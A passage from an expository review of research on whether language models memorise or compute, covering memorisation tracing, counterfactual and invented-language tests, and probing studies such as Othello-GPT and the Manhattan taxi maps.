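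The thresholds in this test were tiny, between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. A 50-token stretch has a probability of 10⁻²¹ if the model gives each token a probability of about 0.38, which is a good guess but far from certain. In practice, the model would never produce most of this text word for word. With 100,000 attempts at each stretch, it would reproduce about 12% of *The Da Vinci Code*. Training on a particular book can therefore improve a model's predictions without making it reproduce the book word for word.

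*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool for comparing the output of OLMo models with their training data. The tool finds the longest word-for-word matches between a model's answer and 4.6 trillion tokens of training data, then highlights those made up of the rarest tokens. It traced "I'm going on an adventure", from a story in the style of Tolkien, to fan fiction about hobbits. It also found a line from a correct solution to a competition maths problem in the post-training data. The line calculates the number of ways to choose 4 things out of 10, which is 210.

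These examples show that phrases which look creative or clever may have precedents, but not how the model produced the rest of the answer. The line containing 210 is useful only to a model that has already set up the problem so that it needs that number. The tool doesn't measure what share of an answer is copied, because it shows only the most distinctive matches and doesn't look for matches that run past the end of a sentence. Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the output.

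Exact search can also miss copying. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace was much worse than a rival method at finding the source, because each new name breaks up the match.

Even text that is certainly new may come from a simple rule. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 invented words with definitions and asked for example sentences. They defined "to screeg" something as to swing a sword at it, and GPT-3 began its sentence with "We screeghed at each other for several minutes". GPT-3 can't have copied this, but it could have produced most of it by adding a past-tense ending and putting the word where a verb like "fought" would go.

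### Predicting the next token by counting

In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built an n-gram model with no limit on context length. The model finds the longest run of tokens at the end of the prompt that also occurs in a body of text, then counts which tokens followed it each time it occurred. They used 360 billion tokens of the Pile, after removing documents that overlapped with the test texts.

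On human-written text, this method gave more than half of its probability to the correct next token 47% of the time, compared with 29% for a five-gram model. When the match was at least 15 tokens long, the figure was above 75%. Such long matches were unusual, though. The median was six tokens, so human writing soon stops matching any text in even a very large collection.

The method was good at finishing long words such as "hippopotamus", common phrases, and names that had already begun. It was poor at recalling facts, for example at predicting the first token of a name, where the preceding words provide few clues. When Liu and colleagues combined it with neural models to write text, it sometimes predicted completely irrelevant tokens, which made the text go off topic.

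They then had Llama-2, GPT-J and GPT-Neo models continue texts from the Pile, and compared the results with the counts. Overall, the models' text agreed with the counts about as often as human text did. Such agreement doesn't show that a writer, whether a person or a model, is counting, because any good predictor will agree with the counts wherever they are a good guide.

How much the same model copies also depends partly on how the program picks tokens. When it always took the likeliest token, Llama-2 70B's text had longer matches with the Pile than human text does. When it drew at random from the likelier tokens, the matches were about as long as in human text. In a 2021 study, McCoy and colleagues used a tool called RAVEN to measure how many n-grams (sequences of n tokens) in generated text are absent from the training data. Carlini and colleagues report that McCoy's team found more new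 n-grams with random sampling.

There is also some direct evidence that neural models do not just reproduce the longest-match counts. GPT-J was trained on the Pile, but its average loss on new text still fell from about 1.87 to 1.77 per token when Liu and colleagues mixed its probabilities with counts from the Pile. Adding those counts would have made no difference if GPT-J had already been computing them.

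A model might still use simpler rules. Nguyen (2024) tested a large set of them in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*. After "the tired dog", for example, one rule counts what followed those exact words in the training text. Another ignores "tired" and counts what followed "the dog". A third counts what followed "the", then any word, then "dog". Applying these options to up to seven tokens of context gives 378 rules.

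For each prediction, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's. The table shows how often that rule and the model had the same top choice. For comparison, it also shows how often the model agreed with a single fixed rule that always uses the longest match of up to seven tokens.

| Model and test text | Best of 378 rules | One fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters, simple children's stories | 79% | 57% |
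| 1.4 billion parameters, Wikipedia | 68% | 44% |

The method behind the higher figures uses the model's answer to choose the rule, and with enough rules to choose from, one will nearly always agree with that answer. Nguyen also compared the full probabilities, though, and the rules' probabilities did get closer to the model's as the set of rules grew. Nguyen calls the rules descriptions rather than explanations because they give no way to tell in advance which one will fit. Something in the network must do the equivalent of choosing a rule, and these results are consistent with it using either the whole story so far or a guess about how the story will end.

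Nguyen also followed the smaller model through training. Its predictions first moved closer to the rules that use short contexts, then moved away from them while still getting closer to rules that use six or seven tokens. The model seems to rely less on simple word counts as training continues. Nguyen doubts that such rules could explain how a model responds to a request for something like a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics.

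Transformers can in principle represent any n-gram model, but *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) notes that this doesn't mean they rely on one. Transformers learned n-gram models with arbitrary next-token probabilities less well than ordinary counting methods did.

### GPT-3's sums

Brown and colleagues at OpenAI had access to GPT-3's training data and searched it for runs of 13 words that also appeared in test questions. The search flagged more than half of the questions in a quarter of the benchmarks, but leaving those questions out usually made almost no difference to the score. In three reading tests, every overlap they inspected was in the reading passage, and the questions and answers were not in the training data.

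Brown and colleagues' most informative check was on arithmetic. With worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3 correctly answered 80.2% of 2,000 three-digit additions and 94.2% of 2,000 three-digit subtractions. The researchers searched the training data for these problems, written either with symbols or with words such as "plus", and found 17 of the additions (0.8%) and 2 of the subtractions (0.1%). Even if GPT-3 had memorized all 17 additions, they would account for about 1% of the additions it got right.

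The search would have missed sums in other formats, such as columns of figures. It also covered only three-digit problems. There are a million three-digit additions but only 10,000 two-digit ones, so GPT-3's perfect score on two-digit addition is weaker evidence that it calculates.

GPT-3 often failed to carry a 1 when adding, which would turn 358 + 267 into 615 instead of 625. A model that works through the digits imperfectly is more likely to make this mistake than one that looks up stored answers. Brown and colleagues take it as a sign that GPT-3 was attempting the calculation.

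*Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* (2021) describes a case that suggests memorization. GPT-3 correctly answered 99999999 to 12345678 + 87654321, a sum that appears on many web pages. When the researchers dropped the last digit of the second number, it gave the same answer, although the right one is 21111110. They guess that GPT-3 can't calculate and that it remembers small sums too, because those also appear often online. GPT-3 may well have recalled the eight-digit sum, but OpenAI's search makes memory an unlikely explanation for most of the three-digit sums. It may well have computed those, by some method that can't be determined from its answers alone.

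## Tests on tasks unlike familiar text

GPT-3 probably didn't copy most of its three-digit sums from its training text, but they still resembled other sums there. A harder test is a task where the most familiar continuation is wrong. A model that answers correctly can't just be choosing the most familiar continuation.

### GPT-3's psychology tests

Binz and Schulz (2023), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, treated GPT-3 as a participant in psychology experiments. They began with twelve short scenarios, mostly from famous studies. GPT-3 got six right and made common human mistakes on the other six. In one scenario, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the participant must choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people choose A and 4. GPT-3 chose A and 7, which is correct, because a vowel behind the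 7 would break the rule.

When Binz and Schulz listed the same cards as 4, 7, A and K, GPT-3 chose A and K. They also gave it the puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but GPT-3 gave the tempting answer of 10 cents. It gave the same answer when the puzzle said that the bat cost $1.00 more than the bat, which is impossible. GPT-3's training data probably included the original problems or similar ones, and these failures suggest that it was partly responding to the familiar wording.

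Binz and Schulz then used experiments in which a program generates new text each time. In one, the player repeatedly chooses between two spaceships. Each ship flies to its own planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30%, and on arrival the player trades with an alien for treasure or junk. If the player takes the ship for planet X but lands on planet Y and finds treasure, someone who simply repeats whatever came before a reward will take the same ship again, while someone who uses the rules of the game will switch, because the other ship reaches planet Y more often. GPT-3 tended to switch, both in this story and in one about magic carpets and mountains, so it was apparently using the rules of the game.

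GPT-3 did badly on a test of cause and effect. Binz and Schulz told it that substance A in a wine cask causes substances B and C. Finding B in a cask is then a sign that A is there, and therefore C too, but adding B by hand is no evidence of C. GPT-3's predictions mostly reflected this difference. In another version, B causes A and A causes C, so adding B should make C as likely as finding B does. GPT-3 gave the same predictions as before. Binz and Schulz conclude that its success on the first version was probably accidental.

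### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

When told that a b c d becomes a b c e and asked what i j k l becomes, most people say i j k m. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave puzzles like this to GPT-3 and 57 undergraduates in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), and GPT-3 did better overall. They used text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions.

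The alphabet is a very familiar sequence, so Damian Hodel and Jevin West shuffled it in *Response* (2023) and also used puzzles with steps of two letters. GPT-3 did worse on these versions. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) reports a larger comparison with 263 people. Lewis and Mitchell moved between 2 and 20 letters, or replaced the alphabet with a sequence of symbols, and showed the new order with each puzzle. If b and u have swapped places, for example, the letter after r s t is b, although r s t u is far more common in ordinary text.

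On the simplest puzzles, people averaged 75% across all the alphabets, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. People did about as well with the altered alphabets as with the normal one, but the models did much worse with the altered ones. The gap between people and models was smaller on more complex puzzles, where both did poorly.

Lewis and Mitchell also tested GPT-4 on grids of digits with one cell missing. In the original grids the missing cell was always the last, so the answer was also the next thing in the text. When they put the gap in a random position, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose slightly, from 72% to 77%. Replacing the digits with symbols had little effect on GPT-4's accuracy or people's.

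Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that a shuffled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy, because the solver has to work out each letter's position in a list. GPT-4 did about as well as people when they let it write and run code, which it used to find the positions. Writing out its reasoning may also have helped, since GPT-4 usually did so with code but had to give only the answer without it. Lewis and Mitchell had checked that the models could usually name the next letter in an altered alphabet, so counting is unlikely to explain every failure.

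Researchers also disagree about whether models can track what other people believe. Keller and Eisenmann describe a test by Tomer Ullman in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". If the bag is transparent, the label shouldn't fool them, but GPT-3.5 often overlooked this. Pi and colleagues later found that many such errors went away when the story spelled out what such details implied, for instance that a person can see into a transparent bag. A model can fail a test like this by missing one step, even if it can do the rest.

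The best current models have little trouble with the shuffled alphabet. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) tested five models on Webb and colleagues' puzzles. GPT-5.4 got 99% right with steps of one letter and 97% with steps of two. GLM-5.3 got 59% and 30%. People in the earlier study averaged 51.5% with steps of two. The puzzles were already public, so newer models may have seen them in training. But GPT-4 with code did just as well on a newly shuffled alphabet, which suggests that success doesn't depend on having seen a particular alphabet.

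### Familiar tasks with new rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, applied the same idea to eleven tasks. They kept the general method of each task and changed one of its usual assumptions. One task was addition in base nine, where 35 + 26 is 62 because you carry at nine instead of ten. A model that adds in base ten will wrongly answer 61. Other tasks included programming in a version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, and judging chess openings after the knights and bishops had swapped places.

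A model might fail because it ignored the new rule, so Wu and colleagues also asked easier questions to check for this, such as which number comes next in base nine. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2. On most of the altered tasks, the models did better than chance but consistently worse than on the originals. They conclude that the models have some general skill at these tasks but also rely on procedures that work only under the usual rules.

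The drop alone doesn't show that a model was reciting. People who learned arithmetic in base ten also make more mistakes in base nine, because they have practised it less. But an answer that is correct only in base nine can't come from base-ten habits alone.

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) kept the procedure for a task the same while varying how probable the correct answer was as a piece of text. One task was to decode messages in which every letter had been shifted 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages when the answer was a likely string of words, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. A program that followed the rule exactly would decode both kinds equally well.

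This is the kind of error to expect from a text predictor that decodes imperfectly. By Bayes' rule,

p(answer | coded message) ∝ p(answer) × p(coded message | answer)

The first factor on the right is how common the answer is as text, and the second is how well it fits the code. Suppose a model's rough decoding favours the correct sentence over a similar one by 10 to 1, but the similar sentence is 100 times as common. The model will then favour the wrong sentence by 10 to 1. With perfect decoding, the second factor would be zero for every wrong sentence, so it wouldn't matter how common they were.

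GPT-4's results are consistent with it partly decoding the messages and partly favouring likely text. Guessing common phrases would not easily explain how it got even 13% of the unlikely messages right. In 2024, McCoy and colleagues repeated the tests on o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. This training reduced the effect of next-token prediction but did not remove it. o1 did much better than GPT-4, but still decoded only 47% of the least likely messages, compared with 92% of the most likely. It also tended to use fewer reasoning tokens when the answer was likely.

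### Invented languages

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested a strong version of the stochastic parrot thesis, which holds that surface patterns, such as which tokens tend to occur together, can explain everything a model does. They invented languages and asked models to write in them, using prompts that described each language's rules but gave no examples of correct output.

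The team tested GPT-4o, the instruction-tuned OLMo 2, the base version of Llama 3 70B, and Qwen3 with "thinking" on and off. When it is on, Qwen3 writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each model responded 50 times to each set of rules, and most sets came in three wordings. The team also searched eight large collections of training text for 19 phrases from the prompts and answers. They found only one, a paraphrase of a single rule, in unrelated documents about embroidery files and email links.

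The first experiment tested whether models merely repeat unusual material from the prompt. In two conditions, the researchers gave the models a list of letter pairs that are rare in English, such as "qj" and "vx". In the first, they told the models to write an ordinary English story anyway. In the second, they described the pairs as the building blocks of a new language and told the models to write the story in that language. In a third condition, they asked for an ordinary story without providing the list. The table shows the median share of the stories' letter pairs that were on the list.

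| Model | No list, English story | List given, English story | List given, story in new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 57% |
| OLMo 2 | 0% | 0.6% | 71% |
| Qwen3, thinking on | 0% | 2.1% | 63% |
| Qwen3, thinking off | 0% | 4.2% | 40% |
| Llama 3, base | 0% | 0% | 0.04% |

Seeing the list had a small effect, but most of the models used the pairs heavily only when the instructions called for them. The exception was Llama, whose use of the pairs in the new language was not reliably higher than when it had merely seen the list. (The figures for GPT-4o, OLMo and Qwen3 with thinking on leave out surrounding text that was not part of the story.)

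In the second experiment, each clause needed an extra verb that had nothing to do with its meaning, marked with the ending "-qw". One version of the prompt included an instruction that this verb should feel random and be unrelated to the main verb. Verbs near each other in English usually have related meanings, so this instruction goes against a strong pattern in the training text. Every model produced verb pairs that were less similar in meaning with this instruction. The models were less consistent about marking the extra verbs correctly.

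In the third experiment, the models translated between two invented languages and had to follow about 15 rules at once. In the first language, "qtoqw" means "smiled", because "-qw" marks the past tense. In the second, the past ending is "-jx" and "-qw" marks the future, so a model that copies the word will produce one that means "will smile". The verb also moves from the end of the sentence to the middle, and "Mary's mother" becomes roughly "she-before-Mary". All the models' translations were closer to the correct one than random strings were.

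A harder version used digits and punctuation for the answer, so that it shared no characters with the prompt. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median similarity to the correct answer was 0.65 for Qwen3 with thinking on, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for both OLMo and Llama. Some of Qwen3's translations with thinking on matched the answer key exactly.

Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that the models must represent some of the instructions' meaning, and that this refutes the strong parrot thesis even for base models. The argument is convincing for Qwen3 and GPT-4o. Copying from the prompt can't explain why the same list of letter pairs has such different effects, and counts of common continuations can't produce a translation into digits that follows about 17 unfamiliar rules.

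The argument is much weaker for base models, which matter most for a comparison with GPT-3. Llama, the only base model in the study, showed no clear effect in the story experiment and had no measurable success on the translation into digits. It did better on the easier translation, but only compared with random strings, and a model could beat those by copying pieces of the prompt. The verb experiment is the best evidence that Llama followed the content of an instruction.

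The study also does little to challenge Bender's own position, because a system could apply 17 translation rules perfectly without intending to communicate anything. But the experiments are evidence against the narrower claim that a model can only continue text in ways that resemble its training data.

### New mathematics and everyday questions in 2026

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). Erdős expected that the maximum number of pairs of points exactly one unit apart in a plane would grow only slightly faster than the number of points. Nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof. The model can't have copied the disproof from its training text, because the problem had been open for eighty years.

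The model may still have combined methods it learned from human proofs, as mathematicians do, but this counts as reproducing patterns only in the broadest sense.

The best models are less dependable on easy questions than their single-try scores suggest. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that some model had already got wrong. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

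That drop is weaker evidence of shallow processing than it seems. A model that is right 97% of the time, with its errors spread at random, would get five tries in a row right only 86% of the time, even if the wording never changed. Most of the wrong answers (73%) also came from misreading images, which GPT-3 could not take in. Still, a single correct answer from a current model is weaker evidence of a stable ability than one from a person. The same was true of GPT-3 when Binz and Schulz reordered its cards.

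None of these results shows what the original GPT-3 could do, because current models have had post-training and many write out long reasoning before they answer.

### How different mechanisms can give the same answer

A model that correctly adds 35 and 26 in base nine might carry at nine, or it might convert both numbers to base ten, add them and convert the result back. Both methods give 62. Mistakes can offer a clue, since a model that often answers 61 is probably adding as if in base ten, but a correct answer doesn't show which of the two methods the model used. Long and colleagues likewise note that accuracy on their analogy puzzles doesn't reveal the process behind an answer.

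Keller and Eisenmann describe a framework by Chen and colleagues that separates accounts of understanding based on ability from those based on internal models. Reliable success on varied tasks is enough to show understanding if understanding is an ability, but it is only indirect evidence if understanding requires a suitable internal representation.

Anticipation raises the same problem. In Zimmerman and colleagues' translation task, the verb comes last in the original sentence but before the object in the translation. One model might represent the whole translation before it writes the first word. Another might choose each word only when it is due, since the original sentence stays in the prompt. Both could write the same translation and differ only in their hidden states.

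## Probing for what a text describes

To find out what a model's hidden states contain, researchers usually start with probes. Most probing studies test for a world model, an internal representation of the situation that a text describes or that produced it, such as the position of the pieces in a game. This is a more basic question than whether a model plans, since a guess about how a detective story will end would have to build on a representation like this.

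### How a probe works

The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, takes a hidden state h and computes

softmax(Wh + b)

W is a table of numbers with one row for each possible answer, such as "noun" or "verb" in a test for parts of speech. The probe multiplies each row by h and adds that answer's entry in b, which gives one score per answer. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, as in the three-word example.

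To train the probe, researchers run the language model on many texts, save the hidden states at one layer and label each with the right answer. They then adjust W and b until the probe gives the right answers high probability, keeping the language model's own parameters fixed. They evaluate the probe on held-out examples, because a probe with thousands of parameters can memorise its training examples. If the answer is a quantity, such as a year, the probe leaves out the softmax and outputs the number.

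A probe can also be a small neural network, which can find properties that h encodes in a more complicated way. But the more powerful a probe is, the more likely it is to compute the property itself instead of reading it from h.

### Why a high score can mislead

Suppose a probe predicts a word's part of speech correctly from its hidden state 97% of the time. The hidden state may encode parts of speech, or it may encode only which word it is, and the probe may have learned from its training examples that "table" is usually a noun.

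Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "table" might always count as a verb, and trained a second probe to predict these tags. The language model can't have learned the tags, so this probe can succeed only by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the score on the real task minus the score on the random tags. The table shows their results for ELMo, an earlier language model.

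| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network scored 0.1 points higher on the real tags, but it memorised so well that its score is weak evidence about ELMo.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random tags make an odd comparison. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so a probe does best by memorising each word's tag. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Voita and Titov propose measuring how easily a probe can extract a property, by counting the probe's complexity as well as its accuracy.

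A control also has to match the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict which hidden states from written-out reasoning would work when patched into another run. Earlier states worked more often, so a probe could have done well just by detecting a state's position in the reasoning. The control therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position. The real probes beat it by an average of 0.28 and 0.26, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

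Researchers also train the same probe on a copy of the model with random parameters. Even an untrained network preserves some information about the text, so only the probe's gain over that baseline can come from the language model's training.

Even a selective probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. That information may be left over from an earlier step, and later layers may never use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, therefore recommends probes mainly as a source of hypotheses. Ravichander and colleagues (2020) and a review by Yonatan Belinkov (2022) also noted that finding information with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it.

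Elazar and colleagues test for use by erasing the information, which they call amnesic probing. If w is the direction that a yes-or-no probe reads, they replace h with

h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

The product of the new state with w is zero, so the probe gives the same answer every time. They repeat this with newly trained probes until none can find the property. If the language model then does worse at its task, it was probably using what they removed. Barez and colleagues note that a result where nothing changes is harder to interpret, because the model may have a second copy of the information elsewhere.

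### Othello from lists of moves

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one enemy disc in a line between two of the player's own, and trapped discs change colour. A list of moves shows which squares have discs, but not the discs' current colours, since a disc can change colour many times.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from Othello games. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square a player can move to, and it was given no information about the board or the rules. One version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another on a much smaller set of championship games. On new games, the first version's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time. When Li and colleagues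 left out every training game that opened on square C5, one of the four possible openings, the rate was still only 0.02%, so the model wasn't just repeating games it had seen.

They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. A probe that was a small neural network got as few as 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% when used on an untrained copy of Othello-GPT. Linear probes got at least 20% wrong.

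To find out whether Othello-GPT used this board, Li and colleagues changed its hidden states until the probe's output changed the colour of one disc. If the changed board allowed, say, eight moves, they took the model's top eight predictions and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal ones that were missing. There were 0.12 such errors on average, against 2.68 when they left the hidden states alone. The method worked just as well for positions that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 errors against 2.59. No list of legal moves leads to such a position, so the model can't have learned the right answers from similar lists.

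Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the board was simpler to read than this suggested, because Othello-GPT encodes discs as "mine" and "theirs" from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. A linear probe was right up to 99.6% of the time with these labels, compared with 75% with black and white labels. If m is 1 for my disc and −1 for theirs, and p is 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is, then a disc's colour is m × p. A linear probe can add m and p but can't multiply them. Nanda and colleagues could also recolour a disc by adding the right direction to the hidden states at each layer, which left 0.10 errors on average.

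Yuan and Søgaard later trained seven language models, including GPT-2, Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), they report that all seven learned similar features of the board.

Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, Othello-GPT often had the right moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, so it doesn't always work out the board before the moves. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so simpler rules may be enough. But changing the model's representation of the board still changed its moves in late games, so it seems to use both the board and simpler rules.

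A 2024 analysis goes further and describes Othello-GPT as a "bag of heuristics", according to *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025). A heuristic here is a local rule, for example that a disc has changed colour if someone has just played next to it and a certain other square is occupied. The two descriptions are partly compatible, because many local rules together can still produce a representation of the board, and the interventions show that the model's moves depend on one. But a collection of rules may not cover some unusual positions that a general method would.

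Vafa and colleagues also trained Othello models further to write out the board. Models with the Mamba design, an alternative to the transformer, often got the board wrong but still wrote one with the same legal next moves as the real board. This fits their original training to predict next moves, since two boards with the same legal moves require the same prediction. Telling such boards apart helps a model only if the difference matters later in the game.

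### Places, dates and programs

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) studied Llama-2 models, which, unlike Othello-GPT, were trained on ordinary language. These were base models, like the original GPT-3. The researchers entered the names of almost 40,000 places, saved the hidden state at the last token of each name, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from these states. Other probes predicted dates, such as the year a historical figure died.

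They scored the probes with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than always giving the average. The largest Llama-2, with 70 billion parameters, had these scores:

| What the probe predicted | R² |
|---|---|
| Places around the world | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 0.36 |
| Deaths of historical figures | 0.84 |
| Release dates of songs, films and books | 0.89 |
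| Dates of news headlines | 0.75 |

Probes with a small neural network did hardly any better. Smaller models scored lower. The Pythia models also scored lower, and Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because Pythia was trained on 300 billion tokens and Llama-2 on 2 trillion. GPT-3 was also trained on 300 billion tokens, but it is about 25 times the size of the largest Pythia model they tested, so it is hard to say how good its map would be.

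A probe could produce a map that the model doesn't have. Suppose the hidden states encode only which country a place is in, with a separate direction for each country. The probe could learn the latitude and longitude of each country's centre and place every French town in the middle of France. It would score fairly well, but the coordinates would come from the probe rather than the model.

Gurnee and Tegmark tested for this by leaving out one country at a time when training the probe. For each place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. For the largest Llama-2, this share was 7% normally and 16% when the probe was trained without that place's country. Chance would be 50%. The probes tended to put the missing countries in the right direction from the others but not at the right coordinates. Gurnee and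 Tegmark call this weak evidence that Llama-2 has its own coordinates, which the probe converts to latitude and longitude. The model might instead encode which cross-border region a place belongs to. Gurnee and Tegmark also found single neurons that respond to place or date and ran some basic interventions, but most of their evidence is about what the hidden states contain.

A straight line may also be an incomplete description of these representations. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) uses the same data and finds curved shapes for release dates and American places in the hidden states of Llama 2 7B.

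Computer programs allow a cleaner test, because every command has an exact meaning. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a transformer with 350 million parameters on 500,000 short programs that steer a robot around a grid. Each program followed five examples that showed the grid before and after the program ran. The training text never showed the grid partway through a program. Given new before-and-after examples, the model wrote a correct program 92.4% of the time.

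As the model wrote a program, probes used its hidden states to estimate where the robot would be at that point in the program, which way it would face and whether an obstacle would be in front of it. The best probe had a combined score of 82%, and a linear probe scored 63%. In the second half of training, the scores rose along with the share of correct programs.

Jin and Rinard tested whether the hidden states contained only a list of the commands so far, which the probe then ran. They gave the commands different meanings, for example by having "turn right" move the robot forward, and trained new probes to predict what the same programs would do under those meanings. A list of commands would be equally useful for either set of meanings, but the new probes did worse, so the hidden states must have contained some of the results of running the program.

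The inputs and outputs in Jin and Rinard's training text resemble the unit tests in the debate over Bender and Koller's Java example. In this small programming language, next-token prediction was enough for a model to learn to interpret such tests, although Bender and Koller thought that developers would have to equip a model to do so.

### The map of Manhattan

A model can do well on a probe and still behave as if it had no coherent picture of its world. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers with GPT-2's design on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route was a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "south-west". One model learned from shortest routes, one from nearly shortest routes and one from random walks. Almost all the turns they predicted were legal, and linear probes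 correctly identified the taxi's current intersection at least 91% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues argue that legal moves are weak evidence that a model represents the board. They imagine a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, where the players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random uses no information about the board, yet more than 99% of its moves are legal, because the columns are rarely full.

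Their stricter test uses two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. Any continuation that is legal after one route is legal after the other, so a model with a correct map should accept the same continuations after both. The model trained on random walks scored 0.50 out of 1, and the one trained on shortest routes scored 0.10.

They also drew the street map that the routes implied. Even the random-walk model's map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When they added random mistakes to correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. To test detours, they replaced some of the models' turns with random legal ones. Replacing 1% of turns reduced the shortest-route model's share of valid routes from 99% to 69%. The random-walk model's share was still 97% when half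 of its turns were replaced.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a far better map in the random-walk model's hidden states. They averaged the hidden states for each intersection to get one direction per intersection, and used these directions to identify the taxi's position 99.7% of the time on new routes. Other probes correctly predicted where 89% of legal turns would lead.

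The model also used this map. Beckmann and colleagues took routes that were one turn from the destination and replaced the current intersection's direction with that of another intersection where a different turn was needed. The model chose the new turn in 93% of 200 cases. It never chose that turn without the replacement, and chose it 8% of the time when they used the direction of a random intersection instead.

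The model loses track of the taxi's position because it has to fit 4,516 intersections into hidden states of 1,600 numbers, and their directions overlap. The angle between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbour's averages 48 degrees (cosine 0.67), so a hidden state that points exactly at one intersection also points about two-thirds as strongly at another. Late in a long route, if the destination is still far away, the signal for the true position weakens and the noise grows. The signal for a wrong intersection can then be stronger, and the model picks a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is.

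Such situations were fifty times as common in the test as in training. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the correct position, the share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. They also looked at 146 pairs of routes from the stricter test. The hidden states gave the correct intersection for both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed.

This overturns the 2024 conclusion for the random-walk model but largely supports it for the other two. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify 99.6% of intersections in the random-walk model, but only 13% in the model trained on shortest routes and 17% in the one trained on nearly shortest routes. Design also made a difference in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), where deeper transformers did substantially better on the taxi task, while wider hidden states hardly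 helped.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar split between the two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games usually treated openings alike when they led to the same board, while the version trained on championship games mostly didn't, and it failed as soon as the researchers forced unusual moves. Random play covers far more of the possible situations than purposeful play does. Human writing is purposeful too, so GPT-3 probably represents situations that people often write about much better than it represents other situations.

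### Kepler or Newton

Johannes Kepler described planets' orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained them with a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of the planets' positions had an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, and used a program to find the formula that best fitted its answers. For one sample of solar systems, the formula made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. Four other samples each gave a different wrong formula. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law.

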